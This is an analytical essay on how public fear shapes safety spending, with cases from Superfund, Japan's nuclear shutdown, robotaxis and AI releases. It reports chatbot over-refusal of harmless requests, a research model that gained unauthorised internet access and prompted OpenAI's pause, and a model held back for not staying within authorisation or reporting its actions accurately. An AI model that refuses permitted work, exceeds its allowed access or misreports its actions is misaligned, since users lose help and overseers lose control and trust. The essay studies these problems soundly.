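In June 2026, Anthropic's engineers were building a new classifier to satisfy alarmed officials, and they couldn't use that time to work on other safeguards. Every institution has limited staff and money for safety, so addressing a feared hazard usually leaves less for others. The resulting harm is easy to miss because it comes from hazards that nobody was worried about.

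Suppose a nurse has 100 hours to test a charity's chatbot, and donors are worried that it will say something offensive. The first 20 hours of testing for offensive answers would prevent $10,000 of expected direct harm, but another 80 would prevent only $2,000 more, because the nurse would already have found the worst answers. Spending those 80 hours looking for dangerous advice about combining medicines, which no donor has mentioned, would prevent $60,000. Spending all 100 hours on the donors' worry would therefore leave the expected harm to clients $58,000 higher than splitting the time would. That could still be the right choice, but only if the extra 80 hours of testing for offensive answers also saved the charity more than $58,000 in reaction costs.

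Fear can also increase the total effort. If the donors' alarm persuades the board to pay for another 100 hours, the nurse can test for both problems. A critic who claims that fear has misdirected effort therefore has to show that the effort would otherwise have gone somewhere better.

Viscusi's *Risk Perceptions in Regulation, Tort Liability, and the Market* reports that people overestimate small, publicised risks and underestimate large, familiar ones such as heart disease. They in effect assign zero probability to hazards they have never heard of, so an institution that followed their fears exactly would spend nothing on those hazards.

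One of Viscusi's examples also shows how hard it is to tell which fears are exaggerated. Americans in the surveys he cites thought 42 of every 100 smokers would get lung cancer, four to eight times the scientific estimate. They also thought smoking would kill 59 of every 100 smokers, and Viscusi considered this an overestimate too. But later studies found that smoking kills between half and two-thirds of people who never quit, so the public's estimate of deaths was about right.

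### The cost of cleaning up hazardous waste

The best-known measurements of misdirected safety spending come from Superfund, the US programme for cleaning up hazardous waste sites. Congress created it in 1980, after residents of Love Canal, New York, discovered that their neighbourhood stood on a chemical dump. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) compared public and expert views of risk in the late 1980s, hazardous waste was one of the public's greatest health worries, but the agency's experts did not rate it a high risk.

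*The Benefits and Costs of Regulatory Reforms for Superfund* (Viscusi and Hamilton, 1997) examines 150 sites for which the EPA had chosen a clean-up plan in 1991 or 1992. It combines the agency's measurements of chemicals at each site with data on groundwater use and nearby population to estimate how many cancers the contamination would cause over thirty years. The estimated total was 731, including 652 at a single site in Sunnyvale, California. The median clean-up would prevent 0.017 cancers, and the median cost per cancer prevented was $384 million.

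The clean-ups cost $2.2 billion in total and prevent 731 cancers, an average of about $3 million each. That average looks low because a small part of the money prevents nearly all the cancers, as the study's figures show when grouped by cost-effectiveness. "Larger" sites are those that cost more than $5 million to clean up.

| Sites | Total cost | Cancers prevented | Average cost per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
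| Larger sites, under $5 million per cancer | $72 million | 704 | $0.1 million |
| Larger sites, $5 million to $100 million per cancer | $521 million | 22 | $24 million |
| All other sites | $1.6 billion | 5 | about $320 million |

The high costs come partly from how the EPA estimated risk. Its analysts calculated someone's dose of a chemical by multiplying the concentration by how much of it the person takes in and for how long, then adjusting for body weight, and they used a high value for each factor. If three factors vary independently and each is set at its 95th percentile, the chance that all three are really that high is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 8,000. Viscusi (2024) treats this as the chance that the true risk is as high as the estimate, but that chance is greater because the product can also be that high when one factor is extreme and the others are moderate. It is about 1 in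 450 if the factors have equally spread lognormal distributions. Even so, an agency that is cautious about every input ends up far more cautious than it may have intended.

Defenders of this practice reply that risk assessments also leave things out, such as the added danger of some chemicals in combination. Viscusi answers that nobody has shown these omissions to be large enough to offset the exaggeration. Uncertainty is a good reason to give weight to the high estimates, and an average over the whole range already does so. Using only the high estimates for every site also makes it hard to distinguish Sunnyvale from a site where almost nobody is at risk.

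The EPA's analysts also counted risks to people who weren't there. In a case from Stephen Breyer's book on risk regulation, a company fought in court over a $9.3 million plan to burn the remaining contaminated soil at a dump in New Hampshire. The soil was already clean enough for children to eat small amounts of it on 70 days a year, and burning it would have raised the number to 245. But the site was a swamp where no children played, and nobody was likely to build there.

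*Are Risk Regulators Rational?* (Viscusi and Hamilton, 1999) tested what influenced the EPA's clean-up decisions at 130 sites. Officials' target risk levels depended largely on political factors and on biases in risk perception, including the availability heuristic. Officials did not distinguish current risks to actual residents from possible risks to hypothetical ones. Political factors affected the cost per cancer case prevented most at the least efficient clean-ups.

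But officials had less freedom than this may suggest. Hamilton and Viscusi (1999), in *How costly is "clean"?*, note that in 1986 Congress told the EPA to pursue permanent remedies that met strict standards. Resources for the Future's *Cleanup Decisions Under Superfund* examined 110 sites and found that the EPA balanced benefits against costs as far as the law allowed. If so, much of the waste came from the law rather than from frightened officials, although public alarm had helped to produce the law.

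Counting only cancers also understates the benefits. Issues in Science and Technology's *The Superfund Debate*, a critical review by the policy analyst Katherine Probst, notes that the main danger at many old mines is lead, which damages the nervous system. She also objects to judging a site by its total number of cancers, because a family with a badly polluted well gets little protection unless it has many neighbours. This is a disagreement about fairness, and better data can't settle it. She also objects on practical grounds that land use changes. Viscusi and Hamilton wanted the EPA to give less weight to imaginary future residents, but Love Canal became a disaster because people built houses on an industrial site.

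House prices can partly show whether clean-ups had benefits that a count of cancers leaves out. Economists compared the areas around the first 400 Superfund sites with those around 290 sites that narrowly missed selection. Clean-ups cost $43 million on average, but the economists found no clear effect on local house prices or rents. Buyers may not know about every health risk, but prices should have risen if buyers thought the clean-ups had greatly improved these areas.

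None of these studies shows where the money would have gone otherwise. Much of it came from polluters, who would probably have kept it instead of spending it on heart disease. There is a stronger case that the programme misdirected effort among its own sites, since the same engineers and lawyers could have worked on the worst ones first.

### Deaths from Japan's nuclear shutdown

Fear can also cause deaths by prompting precautions that look safe. After a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011, Japan shut down its other reactors, and by May 2012 none was running. Power companies burned imported fossil fuels instead and raised their prices.

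Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021) studied the consequences in *The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production*. Some regions of Japan had depended on nuclear power much more than others, so electricity prices rose by different amounts, up to 38%. Where electricity became more expensive, people used less of it, and more people died in very cold weather, presumably because they heated their homes less. A 2019 version of the paper estimated about 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 cities with 28% of the country's population.

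The 2019 version compared this figure with the number of deaths from the accident. Radiation had killed almost nobody by then, but the evacuation had led to about 1,232 deaths, mostly of old and sick people. That version concluded that the shutdown had probably killed more people than the accident.

That comparison can't show whether the shutdown was a mistake, because closing the other reactors could only lower the chance of another accident, not save anyone from the one that had already happened. If a second accident would also have killed about 1,360 people, including 130 from later cancers, the shutdown saved lives only if the chance of such an accident in those years was above 94%. If it would have killed 100,000, a chance of 1.3% would have been enough. Japanese officials had some reason to consider very bad cases, since during the crisis a government adviser had drawn up a scenario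 in which greater Tokyo might need to evacuate.

The estimate of 1,280 deaths also depends on separating the effect of prices from everything else that changed after the disaster. The government was urging people to save electricity, and *Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) links those campaigns to more deaths on very hot days, when people used less air conditioning. Counting only the effect of prices leaves out these deaths, as well as any from the extra air pollution. But a weaker yen also made imported fuel more expensive, so the shutdown didn't cause the whole price rise.

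A short shutdown was easier to justify than a long one. In April 2011 nobody knew how many other plants had Fukushima's weaknesses, and officials could find out through inspections. As the inspections went on, officials learned less from each month of closure, but people were still paying more to heat their homes. The government could have kept the reactors closed and paid the winter heating bills of older people, who are most at risk from the cold.

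### Robotaxis

Driverless taxis are unusual among AI systems because researchers can count the harm they do and compare it with the harm done by human drivers. In the peer-reviewed study *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared the crashes of Waymo, the largest American operator, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin with estimates for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's cars were in 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or death, 92% fewer that injured a pedestrian, and 96% fewer collisions between vehicles at intersections that injured someone.

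Waymo employees did the study, and the human figures require some guesswork because people don't report every crash to the police. Insurance claims provide a separate check because they don't depend on police reports. A study by the insurer Swiss Re, in which Waymo also took part, found two injury claims over 25.3 million miles, where 26 would be expected for human drivers.

The figures are less certain for the worst crashes, and the true reduction in serious injuries could be anywhere from 39% to 99%. At the US rate of roughly 1.26 road deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would be expected to cause fewer than one death in the study's 56.7 million miles, which is too few miles to show whether Waymo prevents deaths. The results also cover mostly city streets in mild climates. A good average can also hide a specific fault. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars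 had driven past stopped school buses, a fault that needed fixing however few crashes the cars had overall.

In a 2025 survey by AAA, an American motoring organisation, 61% of drivers said they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle and 13% said they would trust one. Few of the drivers surveyed had ever tried one. Human drivers kill around 40,000 people a year in the United States, but this rarely causes comparable alarm. Slovic's participants similarly worried less about familiar and voluntary risks.

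In *The Enemy of Good*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Groves (2017) estimated how many lives might be lost by waiting for safer self-driving cars. They simulated 500 possible futures and compared releasing the cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Early release saved more lives in nearly all the futures over the short term and in all of them over the long term, when the difference was sometimes more than half a million lives. Even slightly safer cars prevent some deaths while engineers improve them, and driving experience may speed up the improvement.

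The main objection to releasing self-driving cars early is that cars only 10% safer than human drivers would still kill many people. If those deaths frightened the public, lawmakers might ban the cars or buyers might avoid them for years. Suppose an early release would save 1,000 lives a year for five years, but a backlash would cause a two-year delay to a much safer fleet that would save 10,000 lives a year. Early release then saves 5,000 lives but risks losing 20,000, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of a backlash is below 25%. Waiting because of the public's fear may therefore save lives even if the fear is mistaken.

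The record so far suggests that a backlash may hurt one company more than the whole industry. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Uber suspended its tests and sold its self-driving business two years later, but other companies continued, and Waymo kept growing after Cruise's driverless service ended. Waymo's cars also appear well beyond RAND's 10% threshold. For cars with their record, fear of a backlash is a weaker reason to wait, and a delay leaves more people exposed to human drivers.

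### Harmless requests that chatbots refuse

When a chatbot refuses a harmless request, the harm is much harder to count than when it gives a harmful answer. A programmer who asks how to "kill" a stuck process can rephrase the question and lose only a few seconds. But a parent who asks at night how much of a medicine is dangerous for a toddler may have nobody else to ask. Newspapers report harmful answers much more often than needless refusals, so developers have an incentive to refuse too much.

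Cui and colleagues (2025) measured such refusals in *OR-Bench*. They generated 80,000 harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, and tested 32 models on about 1,000 of the hardest, along with 600 prompts that really were harmful. Models that refused more of the harmful prompts generally also refused more of the harmless ones, with a rank correlation of nearly 0.9. Many developers had apparently made their models safer partly by making them more likely to refuse prompts of any kind.

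The problem looks much smaller in tests that use less misleading prompts. In its own tests in 2025, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 refused about 0.07% of harmless requests. The two results are compatible, because *OR-Bench* selected prompts that models find hard to judge. But even at 0.07%, a model would refuse 700 of every million harmless requests. These refusals probably affect mostly people who have a good reason to ask about alarming subjects, such as nurses, security workers and crime novelists.

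In 2022 a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong called this kind of visible censorship "safety theater", referring mainly to filters that stopped image generators from producing nudity or celebrities' faces. Since other developers would soon copy the models without the filters, he suspected that companies used them to avoid blame. He argued that a company shouldn't release a truly dangerous model at all, and that filters could hide dangerous behaviour from outsiders who might otherwise report it. He thought the worst effect was on the reputation of AI safety, because people who see the term used to justify blocking a curse word may stop listening when researchers warn of a catastrophe.

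One reader objected that some filtering prevented real abuse, since people had tricked a chatbot for remote workers into making violent threats. The same reader doubted that filters gave anyone a false sense of safety, because most people could see they were only a patch. Other readers said that the handful of angry tweets quoted were poor evidence of public opinion, and that the quarrel between people worried about bias and people worried about extinction was much older than these filters.

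The argument that a dangerous model shouldn't be released at all is weak when the developer keeps control of the model. A filter that stops most dangerous requests and few harmless ones can remove much of the harm while keeping most of the benefit. The argument is much stronger for open models, because anyone who downloads one can remove the filter.

He also advised companies to admit when they were blocking something to avoid a lawsuit, which is good advice because it lets users tell a legal precaution from a warning about danger. But he preferred filtering the training data to blocking requests, partly because users would find it less oppressive. One critic thought this hid the censorship, and wanted companies to make it blatant so people would know what they were getting. Visible refusals also let users complain about mistakes, which few people would notice if the model had never learned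 the material.

### Blocking biology on purpose

Anthropic gave a different reason for the most restrictive safeguard on Claude Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company released the model with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing that this would produce many false positives (harmless requests that are blocked). Its tests had indicated that Fable 5 could significantly help someone developing a biological weapon. Dangerous biology is also hard to distinguish from medicine. For example, scientists developed captopril, a blood pressure drug, from snake venom.

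The alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months while engineers built a more precise classifier. A broad block let programmers and other users have Fable 5 in the meantime. It also inconvenienced biology users less than an outright refusal would have, because a less capable model, Claude Opus 5, answered the blocked questions.

Suppose the broad block cost its users $20 million in total over the summer, and a biological attack would do $100 billion of damage. The block was worthwhile if it reduced the chance of an attack by more than 1 in 5,000. This judgement is about direct harm, and would be just as sound if the public had never heard of biological weapons. But if both the harm and its probability are guesses, a company could justify almost any restriction this way. The company therefore needs to revise the calculation regularly as the evidence and the safeguards improve.

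In August Anthropic retrained the classifier with more detailed rules about what was harmless, which reduced biology-related blocks by about 85%. Students and patients benefited most, because Fable 5 could now explain lab results and symptoms. It still couldn't be used for virology, toxicology or molecular design, which ruled out much of professional researchers' work. Anthropic planned to offer these researchers access through programmes that check who they are.

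Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches dangerous requests, but doesn't say how many it misses. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell whether the 85% reduction came entirely from better accuracy or partly from letting more dangerous requests through. The company also didn't say what share of all requests it had been blocking. Publishing both numbers would let outsiders check whether a safeguard had become too strict or too loose.

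### Hazards that nobody mentions

A developer hears from users whose requests it has blocked, but it may hear nothing about a hazard that has not yet hurt anyone. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) looked for neglected risks in public documents from 200 of the world's largest companies, checking which of 24 AI risks each company acknowledged and comparing the results with the judgements of 272 experts. Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risk.

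Companies that develop general-purpose AI acknowledged discrimination much more often (85%) than misalignment (15%), in which a system pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Almost no company mentioned dangerous capabilities or racing to release AI at the expense of safety, although the experts considered these among the most severe risks.

A company may manage a risk without mentioning it publicly, or mention a risk and do nothing about it. The study also covered only companies listed on a stock exchange in December 2025, which excluded OpenAI and Anthropic. Still, we would expect this pattern if companies mainly disclose the risks others already ask about. Discrimination has led to lawsuits, laws and news stories, whereas few customers ask a company whether its model might pursue the wrong goals.

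Experts who notice a neglected hazard may also decide not to mention it. *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies with 5,342 participants, which found that people are reluctant to warn of unlikely disasters because they fear blame if nothing happens. One study asked 397 Americans to imagine being experts who saw a 5% chance of a virus that would kill millions. In the scenario, a $10 billion vaccine programme would prevent all the deaths. On a seven-point scale, participants' willingness to warn averaged 5.25 if they could do so anonymously and 4.56 if they had to give their names.

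The programme would be an excellent investment. Even if the virus killed only a million people, a 5% chance of it appearing means 50,000 expected deaths. The vaccine would therefore cost $200,000 for each death prevented, while US agencies are willing to spend around $10 million. But there is a 95% chance that the virus never appears and people remember the expert for wasting $10 billion.

To check that low probability was the problem, Caviola and colleagues told some participants about a storm with a 1% chance of killing 100 million people, and others about a storm with a 99% chance of killing one million. The expected number of deaths is about the same, but participants were more willing to give up a quarter of a month's income to stay anonymous when the storm was unlikely. Elected local officials also preferred anonymity more for unlikely risks, and 500 AI researchers expected more criticism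 for warning of an unlikely AI catastrophe than for warning of a likely but smaller harm. Their fear seems well founded, since in another of the studies even judges and lawyers thought a warning was less justified if the disaster didn't happen.

The warnings in these studies were hypothetical, and the effects were modest. Participants in the virus study were still more willing than not to warn under their own names. Real experts also have motives that the studies leave out, such as fame, research money and a sense of duty, and some publicly warn of AI catastrophe. Participants were more willing to warn when others had already done so, which suggests that people are most reluctant to warn about hazards that nobody has raised yet.

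Experts who warn of strange new dangers may also hold other unconventional views. Price (2022), in *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, argues that scientists may dismiss these experts both for their warnings and for their other views, even though wrongly dismissing a warning of catastrophe is extremely harmful. His example is cold fusion, the claim that nuclear fusion can occur near room temperature. Most physicists think the claim is false, so the example also shows why scientists don't investigate every unconventional idea. But a warning that is probably wrong can still deserve an inexpensive test.

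A charity or laboratory can make it easier for staff to give warnings by regularly asking them to list unlikely dangers, with a probability for each. Answering such a question exposes them to less blame than raising the alarm unasked. Caviola and colleagues found that stating the probability also helps, because people blamed a mistaken warner less if the warner had said the disaster was unlikely. They also recommend anonymous warning systems for experts. Anonymity makes it harder to judge a warner's expertise and motives, so someone trusted would need to check them.

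### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026 after it discovered that one of its own research models had gained limited access to the internet. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), frontier training now runs without live internet access, the company's strongest models continually test the containment, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

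These changes dealt with the fault that had caused the pause. By contrast, Japan's shutdown continued for years while people paid for it in higher bills. Stopping work for eleven days was also expensive for a company in close competition with Anthropic and Google. Customers couldn't have seen the danger for themselves, so an institution that waited for public alarm would have kept training.

OpenAI also had reason to consider how its response would look. Officials had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, and news that OpenAI had carried on after the incident could have been ruinous. Outsiders can't tell how much this influenced its decision to pause. That influence matters less than it would for a company that had paused without finding a fault, because the incident was a good reason to stop whether or not anyone else learned of it.

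During the pause, OpenAI also held back a new model that had fallen short in safety tests. The concerns included whether it did only what users had authorised and reported its actions accurately. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, who studies how AI agents interact, compared releasing such a model to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He added that the published information didn't show how likely the model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez, who works on AI governance at Oxford, welcomed the decision but said such choices shouldn't depend only on a company's voluntary process. Independent inspectors could look for faults that a company's own staff had missed or been afraid to report.

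## How perceived risk is manipulated, and what limits it

OpenAI held back a model in the autumn of 2026 because its own tests had found faults. An institution that acts on alarm instead of faults gives influence to anyone who can increase or reduce that alarm, including critics, rivals and the institution's own publicists.

### How a scare feeds itself

*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 2007; first published in 1999) describes how a risk can seem more likely the more people talk about it, which leads them to talk about it even more. Kuran and Sunstein call this an availability cascade and trace it to two motives. In an informational cascade, people adopt a belief because others, who may know more, seem to hold it. In a reputational cascade, people repeat the belief to win approval or avoid blame, whether or not they believe it themselves. Most scares involve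 both motives.

People can be wrong together even if each of them reasons sensibly. Suppose a charity's donors decide one after another whether to call its chatbot dangerous. They begin with no view either way, and each tries a few questions and forms an impression that is right 70% of the time. If the first two donors call the chatbot dangerous, a third with a good impression of it should still agree with them, because two impressions outweigh one. The same applies to every later donor, so fifty donors may call the chatbot dangerous because of two people's impressions. If it is harmless, the chance that both of those impressions were wrong is 9% (0.3 × 0.3).

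The charity should therefore find out how many of its critics have seen a fault firsthand. Two independent bad impressions multiply the odds that the chatbot is dangerous by about five, while fifty such impressions would be close to proof.

Evidence does less to stop a reputational cascade, because the people in it may not be worried. A foundation officer who privately thinks the chatbot is fine may criticise it because her peers do, and may cut the charity's grant to please them. The charity can then face a high reaction cost even though hardly anyone perceives much risk. An anonymous survey could reveal such private views. Another foundation's public support might help the charity more than a test result would.

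Kuran and Sunstein call people who deliberately start cascades "availability entrepreneurs". They may work for companies, governments, newspapers or charities, and their motives may be selfish, altruistic or both. Environmental groups publicise disasters to win tighter rules, and companies publicise enormous damages awards to win limits on lawsuits. Such campaigns often do good by getting people to discuss a long-ignored problem, and Kuran and Sunstein cite the struggle for black civil rights as an example. But the same techniques can also spread mistaken beliefs.

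In 1995 Shell planned to sink the Brent Spar, a disused oil platform, in the Atlantic. The British government approved the plan, relying on Shell's estimate, supported by independent studies, that about 50 tonnes of oil remained on board. Greenpeace activists occupied the platform, took samples incorrectly and claimed that 5,500 tonnes remained. Drivers boycotted Shell's petrol, and the company gave in and dropped the plan. Later audits found 75 to 100 tonnes. Greenpeace apologised for the error, but said it objected to dumping industrial waste at sea whatever the amount.

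Daubanes and Rochet (2013), in *Activists versus Captured Regulators*, use this case to ask whether activists who are sometimes wrong can still do good. In their model, removing a platform safely costs the company c and is worth v to everyone else, so the platform should be removed whenever v is greater than c. A regulator who favours the industry gives the company's costs extra weight, α, and orders the removal only if v is at least (1 + α)c. If c is $10 million and α is 0.5, he does not order it when the benefit is below $15 million. The threat of a boycott can make him stricter, because he would rather order the removal at once than have the company suffer a boycott and then remove the platform anyway.

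Activism helps only under some conditions, because campaigns are expensive and activists usually know less than regulators. It is most likely to help when regulators are biased toward a careless developer. If a charity's chatbot has already passed independent tests, activists have no regulatory bias to correct, so a mistaken campaign against the charity is more likely to do only harm.

### Fake accounts and real anger

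Institutions often use social media to judge how angry people are, but anger is easy to overestimate there. Brady and colleagues (2023) asked Twitter users how outraged they had felt when they wrote particular posts, then asked other people to judge the outrage in the same posts. The readers saw more outrage than the writers reported.

Automated accounts can make a small controversy look bigger. Shao and colleagues (2018) studied 14 million tweets that linked to news articles. Probable bots were about 6% of the accounts but sent 31% of the tweets linking to unreliable sources. They were especially active before an article had spread widely, when a few accounts can start an informational cascade. In an experiment on a news site, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) gave some comments a single fake vote. A fake upvote raised a comment's final score by 25% on average, but other readers corrected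 fake downvotes. So it may be easier to make an accusation look popular than to make one look unpopular.

There is less evidence that fake accounts change many minds. Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018) found that false stories spread faster than true ones on Twitter, but that bots spread both about equally, so human users accounted for the difference. Eady and colleagues (2023) found no measurable link between seeing posts from Russian propaganda accounts during the 2016 American election and changes in people's attitudes. They also found that 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure to those posts.

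Commercial bot counts deserve more suspicion than this academic work. After the restaurant chain Cracker Barrel changed its logo in August 2025, the monitoring company PeakMetrics attributed nearly half of the early posts calling for a boycott to likely bots. But Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) found that a widely used detection tool often mistook people for bots, and companies that sell monitoring benefit from reporting many bots. The target of a boycott may also welcome a high count because it can then dismiss real customers as bots.

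Officials face the same problem when they ask for public comments. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Broadband companies paid for a campaign for repeal that produced 8.5 million of them, and a 19-year-old student submitted another 7.7 million against it.

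A charity can better estimate how much people's reactions would cost it by telephoning its main donors, since bots have no donations to cancel. It should also investigate any specific report of a fault, because the report may be true even if bots are repeating it.

### Danger as a selling point

Developers can manipulate perceived risk too, in either direction. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, saying people might use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. Critics accused the company of seeking publicity. OpenAI released the full model that November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. Restricted releases have since become common among the leading laboratories. In September 2026 Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new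 AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

Critics of such releases say that calling a model too dangerous for the public advertises its power to customers and investors, while outsiders can't check the claim because they can't use the model. Developers can reply that the dangers are well documented. The security professionals who opposed the export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had a strong incentive to play down what the models could do, yet they wanted access restored because the models were good at finding software flaws. This is evidence that the dangers are real, but developers could still be publicizing them to promote their models.

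The amount of money a developer loses by restricting access to a model is some evidence of its motive. A laboratory that gives up $200 million in sales probably isn't seeking only publicity, but one without enough computing power to serve everyone gives up very little. Frightening people can also backfire on the developer if officials take its advertising literally, as they may have done with Mythos 5.

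Developers also have reasons to make a system look safer than it is, especially to regulators, courts and nervous users. A tobacco executive wrote in 1969 that "doubt is our product", and an AI company could likewise profit from doubt about whether its chatbot harms people. It can also silence the people who know most. In 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI apologised and dropped the terms, but until then outsiders couldn't tell whether former staff had no concerns or were afraid to voice them.

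A company may emphasise its model's power to one audience and its harmlessness to another. Anthropic promoted Mythos 5's skill at hacking, then played down the jailbreak that led to the export controls. Both messages may well have been right, since the first was about the model's best abilities and the second about a single jailbreak, but each suited the company at the time. Test results that outsiders can repeat are more useful than either message, as is a published statement of what evidence would end a restriction.

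### Giving in today and threats tomorrow

The nonprofit's advice chatbot was worth $130,000 after subtracting its expected direct harm and reaction cost. Suppose getting it withdrawn is worth $100,000 to a critic, perhaps because he runs a competing service. He spends $30,000 on a campaign that raises the chance of controversy from 25% to 45%.

| What happens | Critic | Charity |
|---|---|---|
| No campaign | $0 | +$130,000 |
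| Campaign, charity withdraws the chatbot | +$70,000 | $0 |
| Campaign, charity persists | −$30,000 | −$70,000 |

The campaign is worthwhile for the critic if he thinks the charity is more than 30% likely to withdraw. Once the campaign has begun, withdrawing costs the charity less than persisting. A charity that thinks only about this project will therefore give in, and critics who know that will keep attacking its projects. The clients lose most, because the chatbot was worth $380,000 to them after allowing for direct harm.

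Persisting can still be right if the charity has other projects to protect. Suppose it plans five more, each worth $130,000 if critics leave it alone and nothing if they attack and the charity gives in. Persisting now costs $70,000 and could protect $650,000, so it is worthwhile if the chance of deterring later critics exceeds 70/650, or about 11%.

The economist Reinhard Selten identified a problem with this kind of reasoning in 1978. He imagined a chain store with branches in 20 towns, where a different local competitor decides whether to open in each town in turn. The chain could start a price war in the first town to deter later competitors. But in the last town it has nobody left to deter, so it will tolerate the competitor there. Everyone can foresee this, so a price war in the nineteenth town would deter nobody, and the same argument applies all the way back to the first. Selten accepted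 the logic but said that in practice he would fight in the early towns.

Kreps and Wilson explained in 1982 why he might be right. Competitors can't be sure what kind of company they face, and a few companies would fight even at a loss. A company that would rather give in therefore has a reason to fight early, to keep others unsure. In the charity's case, a critic stays away if he thinks the chance of resistance is above 70%. When only one project is left, he has to be more than 70% sure that the charity is the kind that never gives in. With five left, the threshold in Kreps and Wilson's model is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, because even a charity that would like to give in will resist to protect the other four. So a modest reputation for firmness can be enough early on, but it becomes less effective as the charity runs out of projects.

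The best evidence that concessions encourage threats comes from terrorist kidnappings, a much harsher setting. Brandt, George and Sandler (2016) estimated that successful negotiations by kidnappers led to 64% to 87% more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013. Kidnappers take hostages to win concessions, but a chatbot's critic may want something else and may never have heard of the charity's last dispute.

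The 11% figure also assumes that the critic is wrong. Suppose he has good evidence that the chance of $1 million in damage is 20%, not 2%. Expected direct harm is then $200,000, and the chatbot would be worth −$50,000 even without his campaign. The charity should withdraw or repair it, and doing so wouldn't be a concession to his campaign. A reputation for never backing down would also discourage the next person who finds a fault from reporting it.

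Some critics can't be deterred. Daubanes and Rochet call their activists "rigid", meaning no payment would persuade them to accept an outcome they oppose. If persisting would deter critics from only one in ten later projects, it would protect $65,000 on average but cost $70,000. The charity would then have to decide on the merits of the current project.

A small organisation may also be unable to survive a loss. If a controversy would close the charity, persisting carries a 45% chance of closure, and there are later projects to protect only in the other 55% of cases. The chance of deterrence would then have to exceed 70/(0.55 × 650), or about 20%, and the threshold would be higher still if the charity's other work were counted. A larger funder could promise in advance to cover such a loss, which would also make the charity a less attractive target.

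The most useful reputation for the charity is therefore one for yielding to evidence but not to pressure. People who only want to make trouble then have nothing to gain, while people who find a fault have a reason to report it. But people will believe the charity works this way only if they can see how it makes decisions.

### Making decisions harder to manipulate

The simplest safeguard is to have different people estimate direct harm and reaction cost, and record their estimates and evidence before any outcry. If a campaign begins and someone wants to raise the chance of harm from 2% to 10%, they have to say what they have learned about the chatbot. If they have learned only that people are angry, the change belongs in the estimate of reaction cost.

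A claimant may obtain written estimates in discovery and use them against the institution that made them. In an experiment with almost 500 potential jurors, Viscusi (2000) found that they imposed heavier punitive damages on companies that had analysed a risk before accepting it. An institution may therefore be tempted to keep no record, but its decisions would then be easier to manipulate, and it could not show that it had been careful.

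Institutions can also ask whether they could publish their real reason for a decision. A charity can comfortably announce that it withdrew a chatbot because 3% of its answers about medicines were dangerous. It would hesitate to say that it withdrew a sound one because a donor threatened to leave, partly because other donors would learn that threats work. Such hesitation is good evidence that the decision is a concession. It isn't conclusive, because an institution may have to keep a security flaw or a client's identity secret for a while. Even then, the institution could show its reasons to an outsider in confidence.

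Setting standards of evidence in advance makes it harder to invent a reason afterwards. Ziosi and colleagues include deciding how much risk is acceptable in risk planning, the first stage of conventional risk management. If that decision waits until after an outcry, people can choose the threshold that gives the answer they want. The institution also has to collect the right evidence. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies how to approve changes to AI agents already in use, such as a stricter safety check. It recommends comparing the possible harm with a ceiling declared beforehand, but finds that ordinary records may not be enough to decide. For example, if a record shows that an agent did harm but not when, it can't establish whether a new check would have stopped the harm in time.

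Fixed standards can miss unanticipated hazards, and developers may learn to pass a test without making the system safer. Institutions therefore need emergency exceptions. Each exception should expire unless someone produces evidence for keeping it, or exceptions will become the usual way to avoid the standard.

Outside verification can change both estimates. Suppose an independent review of the chatbot costs $20,000, confirms the 2% estimate and lowers the chance of controversy from 45% to 35%. The chatbot is then worth +$10,000, so the charity can persist without relying on deterrence. The review might also persuade some sincere critics. But the reviewers must be free to publish a bad result, and the charity shouldn't be able to hire several reviewers and publish only the most favorable review.

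Kuran and Sunstein propose similar protections for government: peer review, cost-benefit analysis, better insulation of civil servants from sudden public demands, and a public website with scientific information about risks. A website could slow an informational cascade by giving people something to consult besides one another. It would help much less against a reputational cascade, or among people who distrust the government. Insulated officials may ignore a public that is right, as officials in Flint did.

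Kuran and Sunstein also discuss laws against defaming products, which can easily be used against honest critics. In 1989 the CBS programme *60 Minutes* reported that Alar, a chemical used on apples, could give children cancer. Apple sales fell, and growers sued CBS but couldn't prove the report false. Thirteen states later passed laws that made it easier to sue for disparaging food. Texas cattlemen used one to sue Oprah Winfrey over a programme about mad cow disease, and she won only after a trial. A similar law for AI might discourage some false alarms, but it would give developers a new way to threaten people who find real faults.

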